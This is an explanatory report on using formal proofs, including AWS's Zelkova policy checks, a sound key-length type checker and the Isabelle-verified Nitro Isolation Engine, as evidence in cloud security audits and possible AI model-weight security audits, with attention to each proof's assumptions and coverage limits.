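# Formal proofs as evidence in cloud security attestations and AI weight-security audits

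## What does an auditor attest, and what does a formal proof show?

A company that stores other people's data usually hires an outside auditor to examine its security and sign an opinion on it. Customers and regulators rely on that opinion because they have no practical way to inspect the company themselves. Most of the evidence consists of documents, screenshots, interviews and a selection of records. Since 2018, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has also used evidence from software that searches for mathematical proofs, a technique it calls automated reasoning. A formal proof here is a computer-checked derivation showing that a stated property holds in every case a mathematical model allows. A machine-checked claim is a statement about a system that rests on such a proof, or on an equally strict automated analysis, and whose check someone else can rerun.

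AI developers may be the next to use this kind of evidence, in security audits of their model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to copy, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for its training or being bound by the limits its developer places on customers.

### The audit

An audit of this kind starts from a claim by the company's management, which accountants call an assertion. *Definitions of terms relevant to attestation engagements*, a glossary from CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms, defines an assertion as a declaration about whether some subject matter meets the criteria used to judge it. In AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024), for example, management confirms "to the best of our knowledge and belief" that the company's controls were effective from October 2023 to September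 2024. The auditor must determine whether the evidence supports that statement.

A control is a safeguard or rule that an auditor checks. It has to be concrete, but the requirements in security standards often are not. *Continuous Compliance* (Kellogg, Schäf and colleagues, 2020), a study from the University of Washington and AWS, gives the example of a requirement to use strong encryption. An auditor might turn it into the control "use 256-bit mode AES", which can be checked because it names a cipher and a key length.

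After gathering evidence, the auditor gives an opinion with reasonable assurance. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ 2022), an American body for the audit profession, describes this as "a high but not absolute level of assurance" and the same level that an auditor reaches on a company's accounts. A review is a lighter engagement that gives only limited assurance. It consists mainly of inquiries and analytical procedures, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026).

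A security audit involves reasonable assurance at two levels. In a SOC 2 examination, the most common kind for cloud services, management claims that its controls give reasonable assurance that the company kept its commitments. The auditor then obtains reasonable assurance about that claim, so neither party promises that nothing went wrong.

Auditors also separate the design of a control from its operation. If a company's rule is that departing employees lose their access on their last day, the design question is whether the rule would keep former employees out if everyone followed it, and operating effectiveness is whether people did follow it over time. A Type 1 report covers design and implementation, and a Type 2 report adds operating effectiveness over a period, according to Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*. An auditor writing for the Cloud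 Security Alliance, an industry group, describes testing departing employees' access for a Type 2 report by sampling people who left during the period and confirming from the ticketing system that the company revoked their access.

### Three schemes

SOC 2 is one of the System and Organization Controls reports, for which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the professional standards. A SOC 2 report contains a description of the system, management's assertion, the auditor's opinion and, in a Type 2 report, the auditor's tests and their results (*Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, 2022). Its criteria concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Customers, business partners and regulators rely on the report, but it is meant only for those who know enough about the system to understand it.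 According to AWS's *SOC* page, Ernst & Young audits AWS, and readers must sign a non-disclosure agreement before they can see the SOC 2 report, while a shorter SOC 3 report is public. AWS's latest SOC reports cover 188 services over the year to March 2026 (*Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available*, 2026).

An audit may cover only part of a service listed in its scope. The 2024 SOC 3 report included Amazon Bedrock, a service through which customers use AI models from Amazon and other companies, but excluded the models themselves from the controls it described. The quality of the auditor also matters. AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that offers SOC services.

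FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the United States government's scheme for assessing cloud products that process unclassified federal information. Federal agencies rely on it when they choose what to buy. Congress put the program into law in December 2022 (FedRAMP, *Timeline*). A new route called 20x replaces much of the narrative paperwork with measurable security indicators. FedRAMP will stop accepting applications by the older route after June 11, 2027 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). AI companies are already using 20x. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that Perplexity had earned the first full certification at roughly the old "moderate" level, that OpenAI's ChatGPT held a pilot certification, and that Anthropic had products in process.

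The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) applies to any organization that stores, processes or transmits cardholder data, or that could affect its security. Card companies and the banks that handle merchants' card payments rely on the standard and decide who must demonstrate compliance. It contains twelve principal requirements, which assessors can test by examining documents and configuration files, observing a task or system at work, or interviewing staff.

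### What a sample misses

Auditors seldom check everything. Kellogg and colleagues report that source code auditors routinely check randomly chosen portions of the code because reading all of it by hand would cost too much. Simple probability is enough to calculate how much a sample can miss.

Suppose that 2 percent of a company's storage folders are open to the public by mistake, and an auditor draws 25 folders at random from a large number. Each draw has a 98 percent chance of landing on a sound folder. The chance that all 25 do is 0.98 multiplied by itself 25 times:

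0.98^25 ≈ 0.60

So about 60 percent of the time the auditor sees no fault. Getting that figure below 5 percent takes a sample of 149. Rare faults are much harder to catch. If exactly one folder in 10,000 is open, a sample of 25 misses it 99.75 percent of the time.

Auditors also look at the process used to configure the folders. If one script sets up every folder, 25 correctly configured folders are decent evidence about the rest, so the PCI Security Standards Council allows smaller samples where a standardized process applies to every item. If engineers configure folders by hand, the same 25 are much weaker evidence. Standardization does little, though, about a single exception that someone made and forgot, and one open folder may be enough for a thief.

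### The proof

A formal proof about a computer system needs a model, a specification, assumptions and a checker. The model describes all or part of the system mathematically. The specification states precisely what the system must do or must never do. The assumptions are conditions that the proof takes for granted, such as correct hardware. The checker is a program that confirms that the specification follows from the model and the assumptions. Three techniques matter for security audits, and they differ a good deal in how much human work they require.

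Sound type checking is the least laborious formal proof method for ordinary program code. The checker takes source code, with short annotations about the values that variables may hold, and returns either a clean result or a list of places where it could not prove that the code follows a given rule. Suppose the rule is that every encryption key must have at least 256 bits (32 bytes). An engineer first specifies, once, which calls to the key-generating library are acceptable; for example, a length in bytes must be 32 or more. The checker then works out the range of values each variable could hold and, at every call that generates a key, tests whether the whole range for the key's length is within the permitted range.

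Kellogg and colleagues describe a function at AWS that would have produced a 128-bit key if other code had passed it 128. A developer annotated the input as always equal to 256, then ran the checker on every program that used the function and proved that none passed 128. Seven AWS teams needed only nine annotations in 107,628 lines of code.

A "sound" analysis, in the technical sense, never passes a system that violates the checked rule, as long as its stated assumptions hold. Most commercial bug-finding tools are unsound by design, because their makers would rather miss some faults than bother programmers with false alarms. Kellogg and colleagues' checker found every mistake in the relevant parts of a benchmark of cryptographic mistakes, while four bug-finding tools found between 0 and 93 percent. However, 22 percent of the checker's warnings were false alarms by the benchmark's own labels,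 and 3 percent were after the researchers relabelled the cases according to compliance rules.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula as input instead of a program. *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, a 2019 post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, describes how AWS applies such solvers to the policies that determine who may read or change stored data. Software translates a policy into logic, and the solver proves or disproves statements about the policy.

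Imagine a policy that lets the payroll team read a folder and also, through an old exception, admits any request from an internal network address. The specification is that only the payroll team may read the folder. The solver then searches for a request *r* that makes this formula true:

Allowed(*r*) and not Payroll(*r*)

If no such request can exist, the policy meets its specification for every possible user and address. Testing every combination individually would be impractical, since the older internet address format alone has about 4.3 billion addresses. In this example a bad request does exist, and the solver returns one, such as a request from an engineer at address 10.0.0.7. An administrator can try that request on the real system. Sometimes the solver returns no answer, which is not evidence either way. People have to write the translator and the specification, but after that, checking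 each new policy takes only computing time.

Interactive theorem proving takes the most work and can establish the most. Its input is a definition of the system in formal logic, a theorem about the system, and a proof script that leads from one to the other. A program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, checks each step and either accepts the theorem or shows where the argument has a gap. The theorem can be far richer than a rule about key lengths. For example, it might be that no sequence of operations on a machine ever lets one customer's program read another's memory. Finding the script for a sizeable piece of software has traditionally taken experts months or years. The check is the same whether a person or a program found the script.

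All three techniques require taking some things on trust. The trusted computing base is the hardware, software and tools that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, and it includes the checker. Kellogg and colleagues found auditors willing to trust the checker, much as they do not inspect the compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run.

### All of the model, some of the world

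AWS has presented proofs as a higher standard than audits. The 2019 post contrasts a proof that a system contains no weak keys with the "reasonable assurance" that auditors traditionally seek. AWS's *Security assurance*, a guidance page the company now keeps for historical reference, makes the same comparison and adds that conventional reports are often out of date before they are published.

For the one rule under test, the comparison is sound. An auditor who samples 25 items will more often than not miss a fault present in 2 percent of the population, while a sound checker with the right specification will catch it, and will also catch a fault present in one item in 10,000. But "anywhere in the system" goes too far. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that their checker covers only Java source code. It skips native code (parts of a program that run outside Java's own environment), and the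 program may link to libraries that nobody has verified. Some modes of the checker also adopt known weaknesses in Java's own rules, and the checker itself may have bugs. A proof that all keys are long enough would also remain correct if an administrator emailed a key to a friend, because the model doesn't include administrators or email.

Sampling and formal proof have opposite strengths. An auditor who opens 25 real folders sees them as they are, including mistakes that nobody thought to rule out in a specification, but has to infer the state of the other folders. For many controls, sampling is the only option, because there is no useful mathematical model of, for example, whether a manager reads the quarterly list of access rights or just signs it.

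A Type 2 opinion covers a past period, commonly a year, while a proof concerns one version of a program or policy. A proof from January is not evidence about code that the company changed in February. To support a claim about the whole year, the company has to rerun the check at every change, keep the results, and show that no change reached the live system without passing the check. An auditor would have to test that last requirement in the ordinary way, because it concerns how the organization operates.

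### Two meanings of "attestation"

An audit attestation is an independent auditor's signed opinion on a company's claims. Remote attestation is a technical procedure that involves no auditor. When a machine starts, a security chip or a protected part of the processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software the machine loads, and signs the fingerprint with a key that only that hardware holds. Someone elsewhere can then verify the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they expect.

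The signature shows which software the machine is running, but not whether that software is secure, since a program with a serious flaw also has a valid fingerprint. It can still help connect a proof about a model to a real machine. If a proof covers a particular program, and remote attestation shows that a particular machine loaded exactly that program, then the claim that the machine runs verified software depends on the chip, its manufacturer, and whoever matched the fingerprint to the code in the proof, rather than on an administrator's word.

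## What has AWS proved about access and isolation?

AWS has published two kinds of proof about who can reach customers' data. The first covers a customer's own configuration, such as whether the rules for a storage folder let strangers read it. The second covers AWS's own code, especially the software that separates customers' virtual machines on a shared server. A bank with flawless access rules can still lose data through a flaw in that software, and good isolation doesn't protect files that a company has made public by mistake.

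### Access policies as logic

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) explains how Zelkova, the AWS tool that applies SMT solvers to access policies, works. A policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies the requests that match it. Whether a request matches depends on who is making it, the action they want to take, the object it would affect, and sometimes circumstances such as their network address. A policy admits a request if at least one allowing statement matches it and no denying statement does.

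Zelkova translates that rule into a formula. If policy *P* has allowing statements A₁, A₂ and so on, and denying statements D₁, D₂ and so on, then it admits request *r* exactly when this is true:

P(*r*) = (A₁(*r*) or A₂(*r*) or …) and not (D₁(*r*) or D₂(*r*) or …)

The specification is a second policy, *Q*, that sets the limit of acceptable access. The solver then looks for a request *r* that *P* allows and *Q* forbids, written as "*P*(*r*) and not *Q*(*r*)".

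Suppose a company keeps ordinary documents and monthly payroll files in one bucket, as AWS calls its storage folders. All staff may read the documents, but only the auditor may read the payroll. In 2025 an engineer wrote a policy with two statements:

- Allow any member of staff to read any file.
- Deny everyone except the auditor any file whose name begins with "payroll/2025/".

The company's actual intention, *Q*, is the same except that the forbidden names begin with "payroll/". In logic:

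P(*r*) = Staff(*r*) and not (Begins(*r*, "payroll/2025/") and not Auditor(*r*))

Q(*r*) = Staff(*r*) and not (Begins(*r*, "payroll/") and not Auditor(*r*))

*P* admits requests only from staff. *Q* forbids a staff request only if the file's name begins with "payroll/" and the reader is not the auditor. *P* admits such a reader only if the name does not begin with "payroll/2025/". So the solver looks for a name that begins with "payroll/" but not "payroll/2025/", and quickly finds a counterexample in an intern's request for "payroll/2026/january". The policy worked until the new year, so an audit that sampled only the 2025 files would have found nothing wrong.

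The engineer shortens the forbidden prefix to "payroll/" and runs the check again. A request that *P* allows and *Q* does not would now need a file name that both begins with "payroll/" and does not. That is impossible, so no such request exists for any file name or any current or future member of staff. Testing the reverse, "Q(*r*) and not P(*r*)", shows whether *P* is stricter than intended anywhere. If no request can satisfy either formula, the two policies allow exactly the same requests, even if they are worded differently.

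Real policies are harder to analyze because they mix wildcards, address ranges and several layers of exceptions. Backes and colleagues classify the problem as PSPACE-complete, so some policies could be too hard for any practical solver, though the ones people write are usually short enough to solve. Zelkova gives the same query to several solvers and takes the first answer, so each of them belongs to the trusted computing base.

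### What customers get

Few customers would write a reference policy themselves, so AWS supplies common ones. *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (Rungta, 2022) describes this as one of the changes that took Zelkova from about a thousand solver calls a day to a billion in five years.

Several products depend on it. S3 Block Public Access, a setting in AWS's storage service, can reject a bucket policy that would open the bucket to the public. AWS Config, which monitors settings, has rules that flag buckets anyone can read or write to. IAM Access Analyzer reports who can reach a resource from outside the accounts the customer has marked as trusted. It can also compare a proposed policy with the existing one, which serves as *Q*, and report whether the change grants new access.

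A ready-made specification saves the customer some work, but it also lets AWS decide what words like "public" mean. According to Amazon's S3 documentation, a policy that allows access from a range of IPv4 addresses counts as public only if the range covers more than 1/256 of all IPv4 addresses. A bucket open to 16.7 million addresses can therefore be classified as not public. That result is correct under AWS's definition, but a customer would be wrong to conclude from it that only their own organization has access.

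A policy proof also depends on things outside the policy. In the payroll example, anyone with permission to take on the auditor's role could read everything, and a different policy governs who has that permission. The program that allows or denies live requests must also interpret policies the same way Zelkova does. AWS has done separate proof work on that program. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov et al., 2025) describes how AWS rebuilt it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and put the new version into service in 2024. The new version handles about a billion requests a second.

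*Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues, 2019) describes Tiros, which does for network paths what Zelkova does for access policies. Tiros combines a customer's network configuration, including the routing tables, firewall rules and gateways, with a logical description of how AWS networks treat traffic. A customer can ask, for example, whether any computer on the internet could open a remote login session on the database server. Tiros either finds a path or proves that the configuration permits none, without sending any traffic. Amazon Inspector, a service that looks for security weaknesses, uses Tiros to report exposed machines. The proof covers only paths through the network itself. If the configuration lets a web server connect to the database, an intruder who takes over the web server can reach the database through it, even though the proof is still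 correct.

### A small program beneath the hypervisor

A cloud server usually runs software for several customers at once. Each customer gets a virtual machine, or guest, which behaves like a separate computer. A program called a hypervisor divides the processor and memory among the guests. A bug in the hypervisor may let one guest read another's data.

The Nitro Hypervisor has isolated virtual machines from one another on EC2, AWS's service for renting them, since 2017. It also contains device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, and its engineers did not design it for verification. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* says that this complexity made a proof of the whole program much harder. So AWS moved the part that enforces isolation into a new, much smaller program, the Nitro Isolation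 Engine. Mulligan (2025) announced it to researchers in December 2025 in *Nitro Isolation Engine*.

The engine runs beneath the hypervisor, with more privilege. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, how much memory each gets and when to move one elsewhere, but it can no longer access a guest's memory or processor state directly. It has to send the engine a hypercall, a request from less privileged software to the layer below, and the engine checks each request before acting on it. The computer scientist John Rushby described this kind of minimal program in 1981 and called it a separation kernel.

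The engine isolates guests mainly through tables that control which physical memory each guest can reach. A guest uses memory addresses that look like those of a real computer, and the processor translates each one into a location in the server's physical memory. Arm processors, including AWS's Graviton chips, do this in two stages. The guest controls the first stage, and the stage-two tables determine which physical memory the guest can reach. If guests A and B both use an address they know as page 5, A's stage-two table might send it to physical page 900 and B's to physical page 412. As long as no private page appears in both tables, neither guest has an address that leads to the other's memory.

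This arrangement shrinks the trusted computing base for isolation, because customers depend on the engine rather than on every driver and feature above it. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a hypervisor driver can make the hypervisor send bad requests, but the engine should reject them. The engine is also smaller and easier to read, which would help an auditor even without a proof.

AWS wrote the engine in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. To make proofs manageable, the engineers used a restricted version, μRust ("micro Rust"), which leaves out some more advanced features. They defined the meaning of μRust programs in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant they used for most of the work.

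### Functional correctness

Functional correctness means that the code does what its specification requires. For each operation in the proof, AWS's engineers wrote a contract consisting of a precondition, which must hold before the operation starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. The theorem has this form:

For every state *s*: if Pre(*s*) holds, the operation finishes, and it finishes in a state *s′* where Post(*s*, *s′*) holds.

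This is "total" correctness because it requires the operation to finish. An operation that crashed, ran forever or wrote past the end of a block of memory would violate it. The out-of-bounds write is a violation because the definition of μRust gives such a program no valid result. The same theorem therefore proves memory safety and the absence of runtime errors, although AWS often lists them as separate achievements.

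Amazon Science gives an example from the engine. A guest with several virtual processors can ask the engine to turn one of them on. A virtual processor that asks to turn itself on must already be running, so the contract requires the engine to return the error code AlreadyOn and leave everything else in the system unchanged. The formal version of this requirement is long, partly because it has to account for several checks that come earlier in the code.

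The engineers used separation logic, which lets a contract describe only the memory an operation uses and guarantees that the operation leaves the rest unchanged. Otherwise, they would have had to list all the rest of memory each time, which would have made the proofs much more laborious.

The proof works backwards from the result. For each piece of code, Isabelle calculates the weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition under which the code is sure to finish correctly. For example, if the result of *x* + *y* has to fit in eight bits, it cannot exceed 255, so the weakest precondition is *x* + *y* ≤ 255. If the contract limits both numbers to at most 100, their sum is at most 200 and the condition holds. If the limit is 200, the sum could reach 400, and the proof fails until someone changes the code or the contract.

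A program can meet its contract and still leak data if the contract is flawed. For example, a contract might allow a request for memory to succeed even if the page already belongs to another guest. So AWS also had to prove that the specified behavior keeps guests apart, which is the purpose of the confidentiality and integrity theorems.

### Confidentiality and integrity

AWS defines confidentiality through a property called noninterference. The idea is to compare two states of the system that differ only in things an observer is not supposed to see. If the observer cannot tell the states apart before a step, the observer must not be able to tell them apart afterwards. Writing *s* ≈ *t* for "the observer cannot distinguish *s* from *t*", and *s′* and *t′* for the states after the same step:

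If *s* ≈ *t*, then *s′* ≈ *t′*.

Amazon Science illustrates a violation with two simple machines, each with a public and a private register (a small storage slot in a processor). The public register holds 0 on both machines, while the private register holds 0 on the first and 1 on the second. An observer who sees only the public registers cannot tell the machines apart. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register holds 1. The public registers now hold 0 and 1, which lets the observer work out the private values. Because the program never copies the private value, a search for forbidden copying would miss the leak.

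The same reasoning explains why the engine must erase memory before giving it to a new guest. Otherwise, what the new guest found there would depend on the old guest's data. Two states that had looked identical to the new guest would then look different, and the theorem would be false.

Complete silence is impossible, since a guest that asks to shut down reveals that it asked. The engine's theorem therefore holds "up to permitted declassification flows", in the words of Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who summarized the work for a 2026 conference on theorem proving. In simplified form, the condition becomes:

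If *s* ≈ *t* and Released(*s*) = Released(*t*), then *s′* ≈ *t′*.

Here "Released" means the information that the specification permits the system to disclose. The theorem's strength depends heavily on what this includes and on what the observer can see. If the list of permitted releases were long enough, or the observer saw very little, almost any system would pass. Chong and colleagues call their definition of the observer "expansive", which is encouraging, but an auditor would have to read the definition to check.

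Integrity is the guarantee that one guest cannot alter another's private state. If guest *j* is a different machine from guest *i*, and a step operates on *j*, then:

Private*ᵢ*(*s′*) = Private*ᵢ*(*s*)

This property compares the system before and after a step in a single run, so a tester could in principle catch a violation by watching guest *i*'s memory while operating on guest *j*. A confidentiality violation may show up only when someone compares two runs with different secrets. Testing finds such faults much less reliably, so the proof adds more to what testing can show.

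The engineers proved both properties on a simplified description of the engine in which each hypercall happens in a single step. They then proved refinement, which means that all behavior under the detailed contracts corresponds to behavior the simplified description permits. Without this second proof, the security theorems would apply only to the simplified description.

### What the proofs take for granted

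Saidi's June 2026 launch post, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, states two assumptions, that the Rust compiler is correct and that the hardware is correct, and refers readers to an AWS whitepaper for the details. The methods AWS used rely on several other assumptions.

The proof applies to the real system only if the Graviton5 processor behaves as the proof describes and AWS's definition of μRust matches what the Rust compiler produces from the code. According to Northwest Quantum Nexus' *Isabelle/HOL*, a repost of an Amazon article, the engineers generated runnable programs from their specifications and used them for conformance tests. These tests provide some evidence of conformance, but they check only particular cases, so they can't rule out mismatches in others.

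Graviton5 has 192 cores, and two of them may call the engine at the same moment, so concurrency needs separate treatment. The code uses locks to make one core wait for another. Mulligan reports that AWS proved the locks and similar mechanisms correct with two other tools, Iris and Verus. Verus checks Rust code against a specification largely automatically, and *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) reports its use on key components of the engine. The overall claim therefore combines results from separate tools, and a reviewer would want to see that the Iris and Verus proofs establish what the Isabelle proofs assume about locks.

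Isabelle is also part of the trusted computing base, though trusting it is probably the least worrying of the proof's assumptions. Only a small part of Isabelle's code can create theorems, so a bug elsewhere in it should not produce a false one. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel, also uses Isabelle. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that the underlying logic is consistent and that the prover checks the proof correctly, and describes a failure of either as very unlikely.

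A more practical concern is side channels, through which a guest can sometimes learn about its neighbor by measuring how long an operation takes or detecting what the neighbor left in a shared processor cache. The public summaries of the confidentiality theorem describe what an observer can learn from the system's state and actions, and mention neither timing nor caches. AWS addresses side channels in how it allocates hardware. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, written before the engine existed, explains that fixed-performance virtual machines get their own processor cores. The precaution is sensible, but it rests on a design argument rather than the Isabelle proof.

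### Coverage

Proofs so far cover only part of the engine's behavior. Chong and colleagues give the most exact account of which parts, and the table follows their list.

| Part of the engine | What it does | Proof in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Core virtual-machine hypercalls | Create, run and remove guests | Yes |
| Guest power management | Turns a guest's virtual processors on and off | Yes |
| Utility hypercalls | Various supporting requests | "Various", with no full list |
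| Abort handling | Responds when an access to memory or an instruction fails | A subset |
| PCI device management | Controls guests' use of attached hardware | Planned |
| Virtual interrupt controller | Delivers signals from hardware to guests | Planned |

The missing parts matter for isolation because many PCI devices can read and write a server's memory directly, bypassing the processor's stage-two tables. A mistake in setting up such a device could expose a guest's memory even if every hypercall in the first row worked perfectly. AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing for AI models, commonly connect as PCI devices, so this gap also affects which claims about model weights a proof could support.

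An unproved operation can also undermine the proved ones. The argument for isolation over time is that if memory is properly divided before an operation, and the operation keeps it so, the next one starts from a safe state. If a faulty device operation left one page in two guests' tables, the next hypercall would start from a state that its contract excludes, and its proof would no longer apply. Saidi therefore limits the guarantee to sequences of events "covered by the verification".

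AWS has not always described the proofs' coverage so carefully. In December 2025 Mulligan wrote that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations", and listed abort handling among them without qualification. In the June post, Saidi wrote that the proofs cover only the hypercalls for starting, running and removing a virtual machine, but earlier in the same post said the isolation properties hold "across all possible system behaviors". Chong and colleagues also kept the phrase "for all operations" in their summary, a few lines before listing what the proofs cover.

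Material for a wider audience states even fewer limits. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, slides for a confidential computing conference, Wilson (2026) claims "No logical errors in isolation enforcement" and does not mention coverage. AWS's product page for the Nitro System describes the engine as enforcing isolation and proving it "with mathematical assurances", also without stating any limits. A customer who reads only the product page would reasonably conclude that AWS has proved isolation outright.

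The later texts probably just describe the work more exactly. AWS is unlikely to have proved everything in 2025 and then lost some of it, because the models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 in 2026. Even so, line count is a poor guide to coverage. Much of the total describes the processor, the code and the desired properties, according to the Amazon article on Isabelle. A longer proof may also just be clumsier.

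AWS's claim to have the "first formally verified cloud hypervisor" also needs qualification. The proofs cover only the engine, which is one component of the Nitro Hypervisor. Researchers at Columbia Engineering had already presented SeKVM in 2021 as the first formally verified system for cloud computing, and Mulligan credits it as an inspiration. Amazon Science makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, calling the engine the critical component of the first formally verified hypervisor deployed in a commercial cloud.

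The result is still significant, because creating, running and removing virtual machines is the central work of a hypervisor, and AWS has formally verified the code that does this in a product in daily commercial use. The closest precedent, the seL4 kernel, is also reassuring. Its developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts, according to the Amazon article, though they still test the unverified parts and some of their assumptions.

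### Where the engine runs, and who can check the proofs

AWS first deployed the engine on its M9g and M9gd instance types (an instance is a virtual machine that customers rent). *AWS' powerful Graviton5 CPU makes its debut in new M9g and M9gd* (Wheatley, 2026) reported their launch on June 10, 2026. Saidi says the engine is available on all Graviton5 instances, and customers don't have to switch it on. AWS has not extended the claim to its older Graviton instances or to those with Intel or AMD processors.

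It is unclear whether any host for AI accelerators runs the engine. Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, and the launch announcements name no accelerator instances. In December 2026 AWS introduced its P7 servers with Nvidia's newest AI chips, and a seventh generation of its Nitro cards, which handle networking and storage. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, citing "enhanced security through Nitro" as a reason to run Nvidia chips on AWS, but does not mention the isolation engine.

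AWS uses the name "Nitro" for the cards, a security chip, the hypervisor and the isolation engine, but only the engine has the Isabelle proofs described above. An AI developer that rents a "Nitro" server with accelerators therefore cannot assume that the proofs apply to that server, and would have to ask AWS which software it runs. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design of the Nitro System in 2023, two years before AWS announced the engine.

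Outsiders can inspect some of the work. In 2025 AWS open-sourced AutoCorrode, its library of definitions and proof methods for reasoning about μRust. The program for *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, a tutorial at the 2026 programming languages conference PLDI, included exercises on examples from the engine. A specialist can use these materials to judge the method, but would need the engine's source code and the complete proofs to confirm the result.

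Saidi wrote in June 2026 that AWS plans to make both available to third parties for independent inspection, but it is unclear whether any third party has received them yet. Isabelle could check the quarter-million-line version in half an hour on an ordinary laptop, but a reviewer would need much longer to read the specifications and decide whether they describe the isolation that customers expect. Until someone outside AWS has the files, only AWS can rerun the isolation proof. A Zelkova result is easier to test because customers hold the policies it concerns.

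## Have auditors accepted proofs in place of manual checks?

Auditors have done so at least once. In 2020, Kellogg and colleagues reported that external auditors of seven AWS services had accepted the output of a sound type checker in place of manual source code review. The checker covered only the control requiring encryption keys to have at least 256 bits, so the services' other controls still needed separate evidence.

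### From screenshots to a check on every change

Before the change, an internal compliance officer asked each team to show that its program followed the rule requiring 256-bit keys. The engineers searched their code for places that created keys and sent back screenshots or links. The auditor read a random sample of these and questioned the team about anything that looked wrong. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the auditor refused to certify the service.

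In this procedure, the auditor samples only from the files the engineers found, so even a bigger sample cannot include a key-generating file they overlooked.

Manual evidence also goes out of date. AWS publishes its SOC reports about nine or ten weeks after the year they cover ends, when the oldest evidence in them is about 14 months old. Kellogg and colleagues cite a Verizon study in which only 52.5 percent of organizations with an active certificate passed their next audit without significant changes.

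Most of the human work with the type checker comes at the start, when a verification engineer and a compliance officer write the rules for each key-generating library. AWS's Key Management Service needed twelve one-line rules, which change only if the library or the compliance standard changes.

The checker then runs on every change a developer submits. If a change requests a 128-bit key, the checker's warning blocks the release until the developer corrects the length. A developer who believes a warning is mistaken can suppress it but must explain why in a code comment.

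The engineers don't have to prepare anything for the audit itself. The auditor rejects the code if the checker gives any warnings. They also search for suppressions and read the code around each one. The auditor can inspect the checker too, since its source code is public.

A team in a hurry could evade the check by suppressing a real warning. At AWS, suppressions were easy to check because developers needed only one in more than 68 million lines of code. If a checker raised hundreds of false alarms, developers would add hundreds of suppressions, and the auditor would soon go back to sampling.

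### Seven services

AWS began introducing the checker in September 2018. The first team the researchers approached adopted it at once and cancelled the meeting arranged to discuss it. By the time of the study, the automated check had run 1,426 times and given three warnings, each of which developers quickly fixed. The number of mistakes it prevented is unknown because most developers ran the checker on their own machines before submitting code. AWS also set up a second automated run so that compliance officers would still see the results if a team switched off its own.

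The most important finding was that engineers on four services had previously given auditors incomplete evidence because they had not realized that some of the key-generation code was relevant. One auditor told the researchers that the checker "eliminates a lot of the trust" auditors had needed to place in engineering teams.

The checker reported no violations in the core services subject to audit, so there is no sign that auditors had certified a service with short keys. There are signs, however, that they had certified some services without seeing all the relevant code.

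The checker saved a little labor. One developer estimated the savings at two hours every six months for each team and control. If all seven teams saved that much on one control, the total would be 28 hours a year. The case for the checker therefore depends more on completeness than on saved labor, at least until a company applies it to many controls and teams.

### 68 million lines

In a second trial, an AWS security team ran the key-length checker and a similar checker for approved encryption algorithms on much more code, most of which was not subject to any audit.

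| | Key length | Encryption algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8.5 million | 68.4 million |
| Packages scanned | 254 | 37,235 |
| Passed with no annotations | 215 | 37,077 |
| Passed after developers added annotations | 23 | 0 |
| Violations | 15 | 158 |
| False alarms | 1 | 0 |

The 15 key-length violations were uses of 128-bit keys, and the other 158 were uses of weak or outdated algorithms. AWS's compliance officers confirmed that none of this code was subject to audit, and a security engineer checked that no production code was affected. The findings counted as violations only because an auditor would have objected to them if the code had been audited.

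In the algorithm scan, 158 packages, or about 0.4 percent, had a violation, so an auditor who sampled 25 packages at random would have had about a 90 percent chance of finding none of them.

The checkers did less well on open-source code. Kellogg and colleagues ran five of them on 654 projects, using software to guess the annotations that developers would normally write. About a quarter of the projects passed, 39 percent had at least one real violation, 13 percent produced only false alarms, and the remaining quarter failed to run or timed out.

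Results also varied by control. The checker for passwords and keys written directly into source code produced 72 percent of all false alarms and raised at least one false alarm in 37 percent of the projects it examined. Key length was one of the easier rules to automate, so the AWS figures are probably close to the best an auditor could expect.

### Why an unsound tool was not enough

Kellogg and colleagues' benchmark results show the risk an auditor would take by relying on an ordinary bug-finding tool. The table gives the results under the researchers' compliance labels.

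| Tool | Mistakes found | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| SpotBugs, desktop version | 0% | No warnings |
| SpotBugs, extra security rules | 32% | 69% |
| Coverity | 38% | 100% |
| CogniCrypt | 61% | 79% |
| CryptoGuard | 88% | 100% |
| Kellogg and colleagues' checkers | 100% | 97% |

Programmers may find CryptoGuard the most attractive tool in the table, since every warning was worth reading. But when CryptoGuard gives no warnings, an auditor cannot tell whether the code is free of mistakes or contains a kind that CryptoGuard misses, so someone would still have to read the code. Kellogg and colleagues report that auditors therefore preferred a sound tool to manual review, but manual review to an unsound tool.

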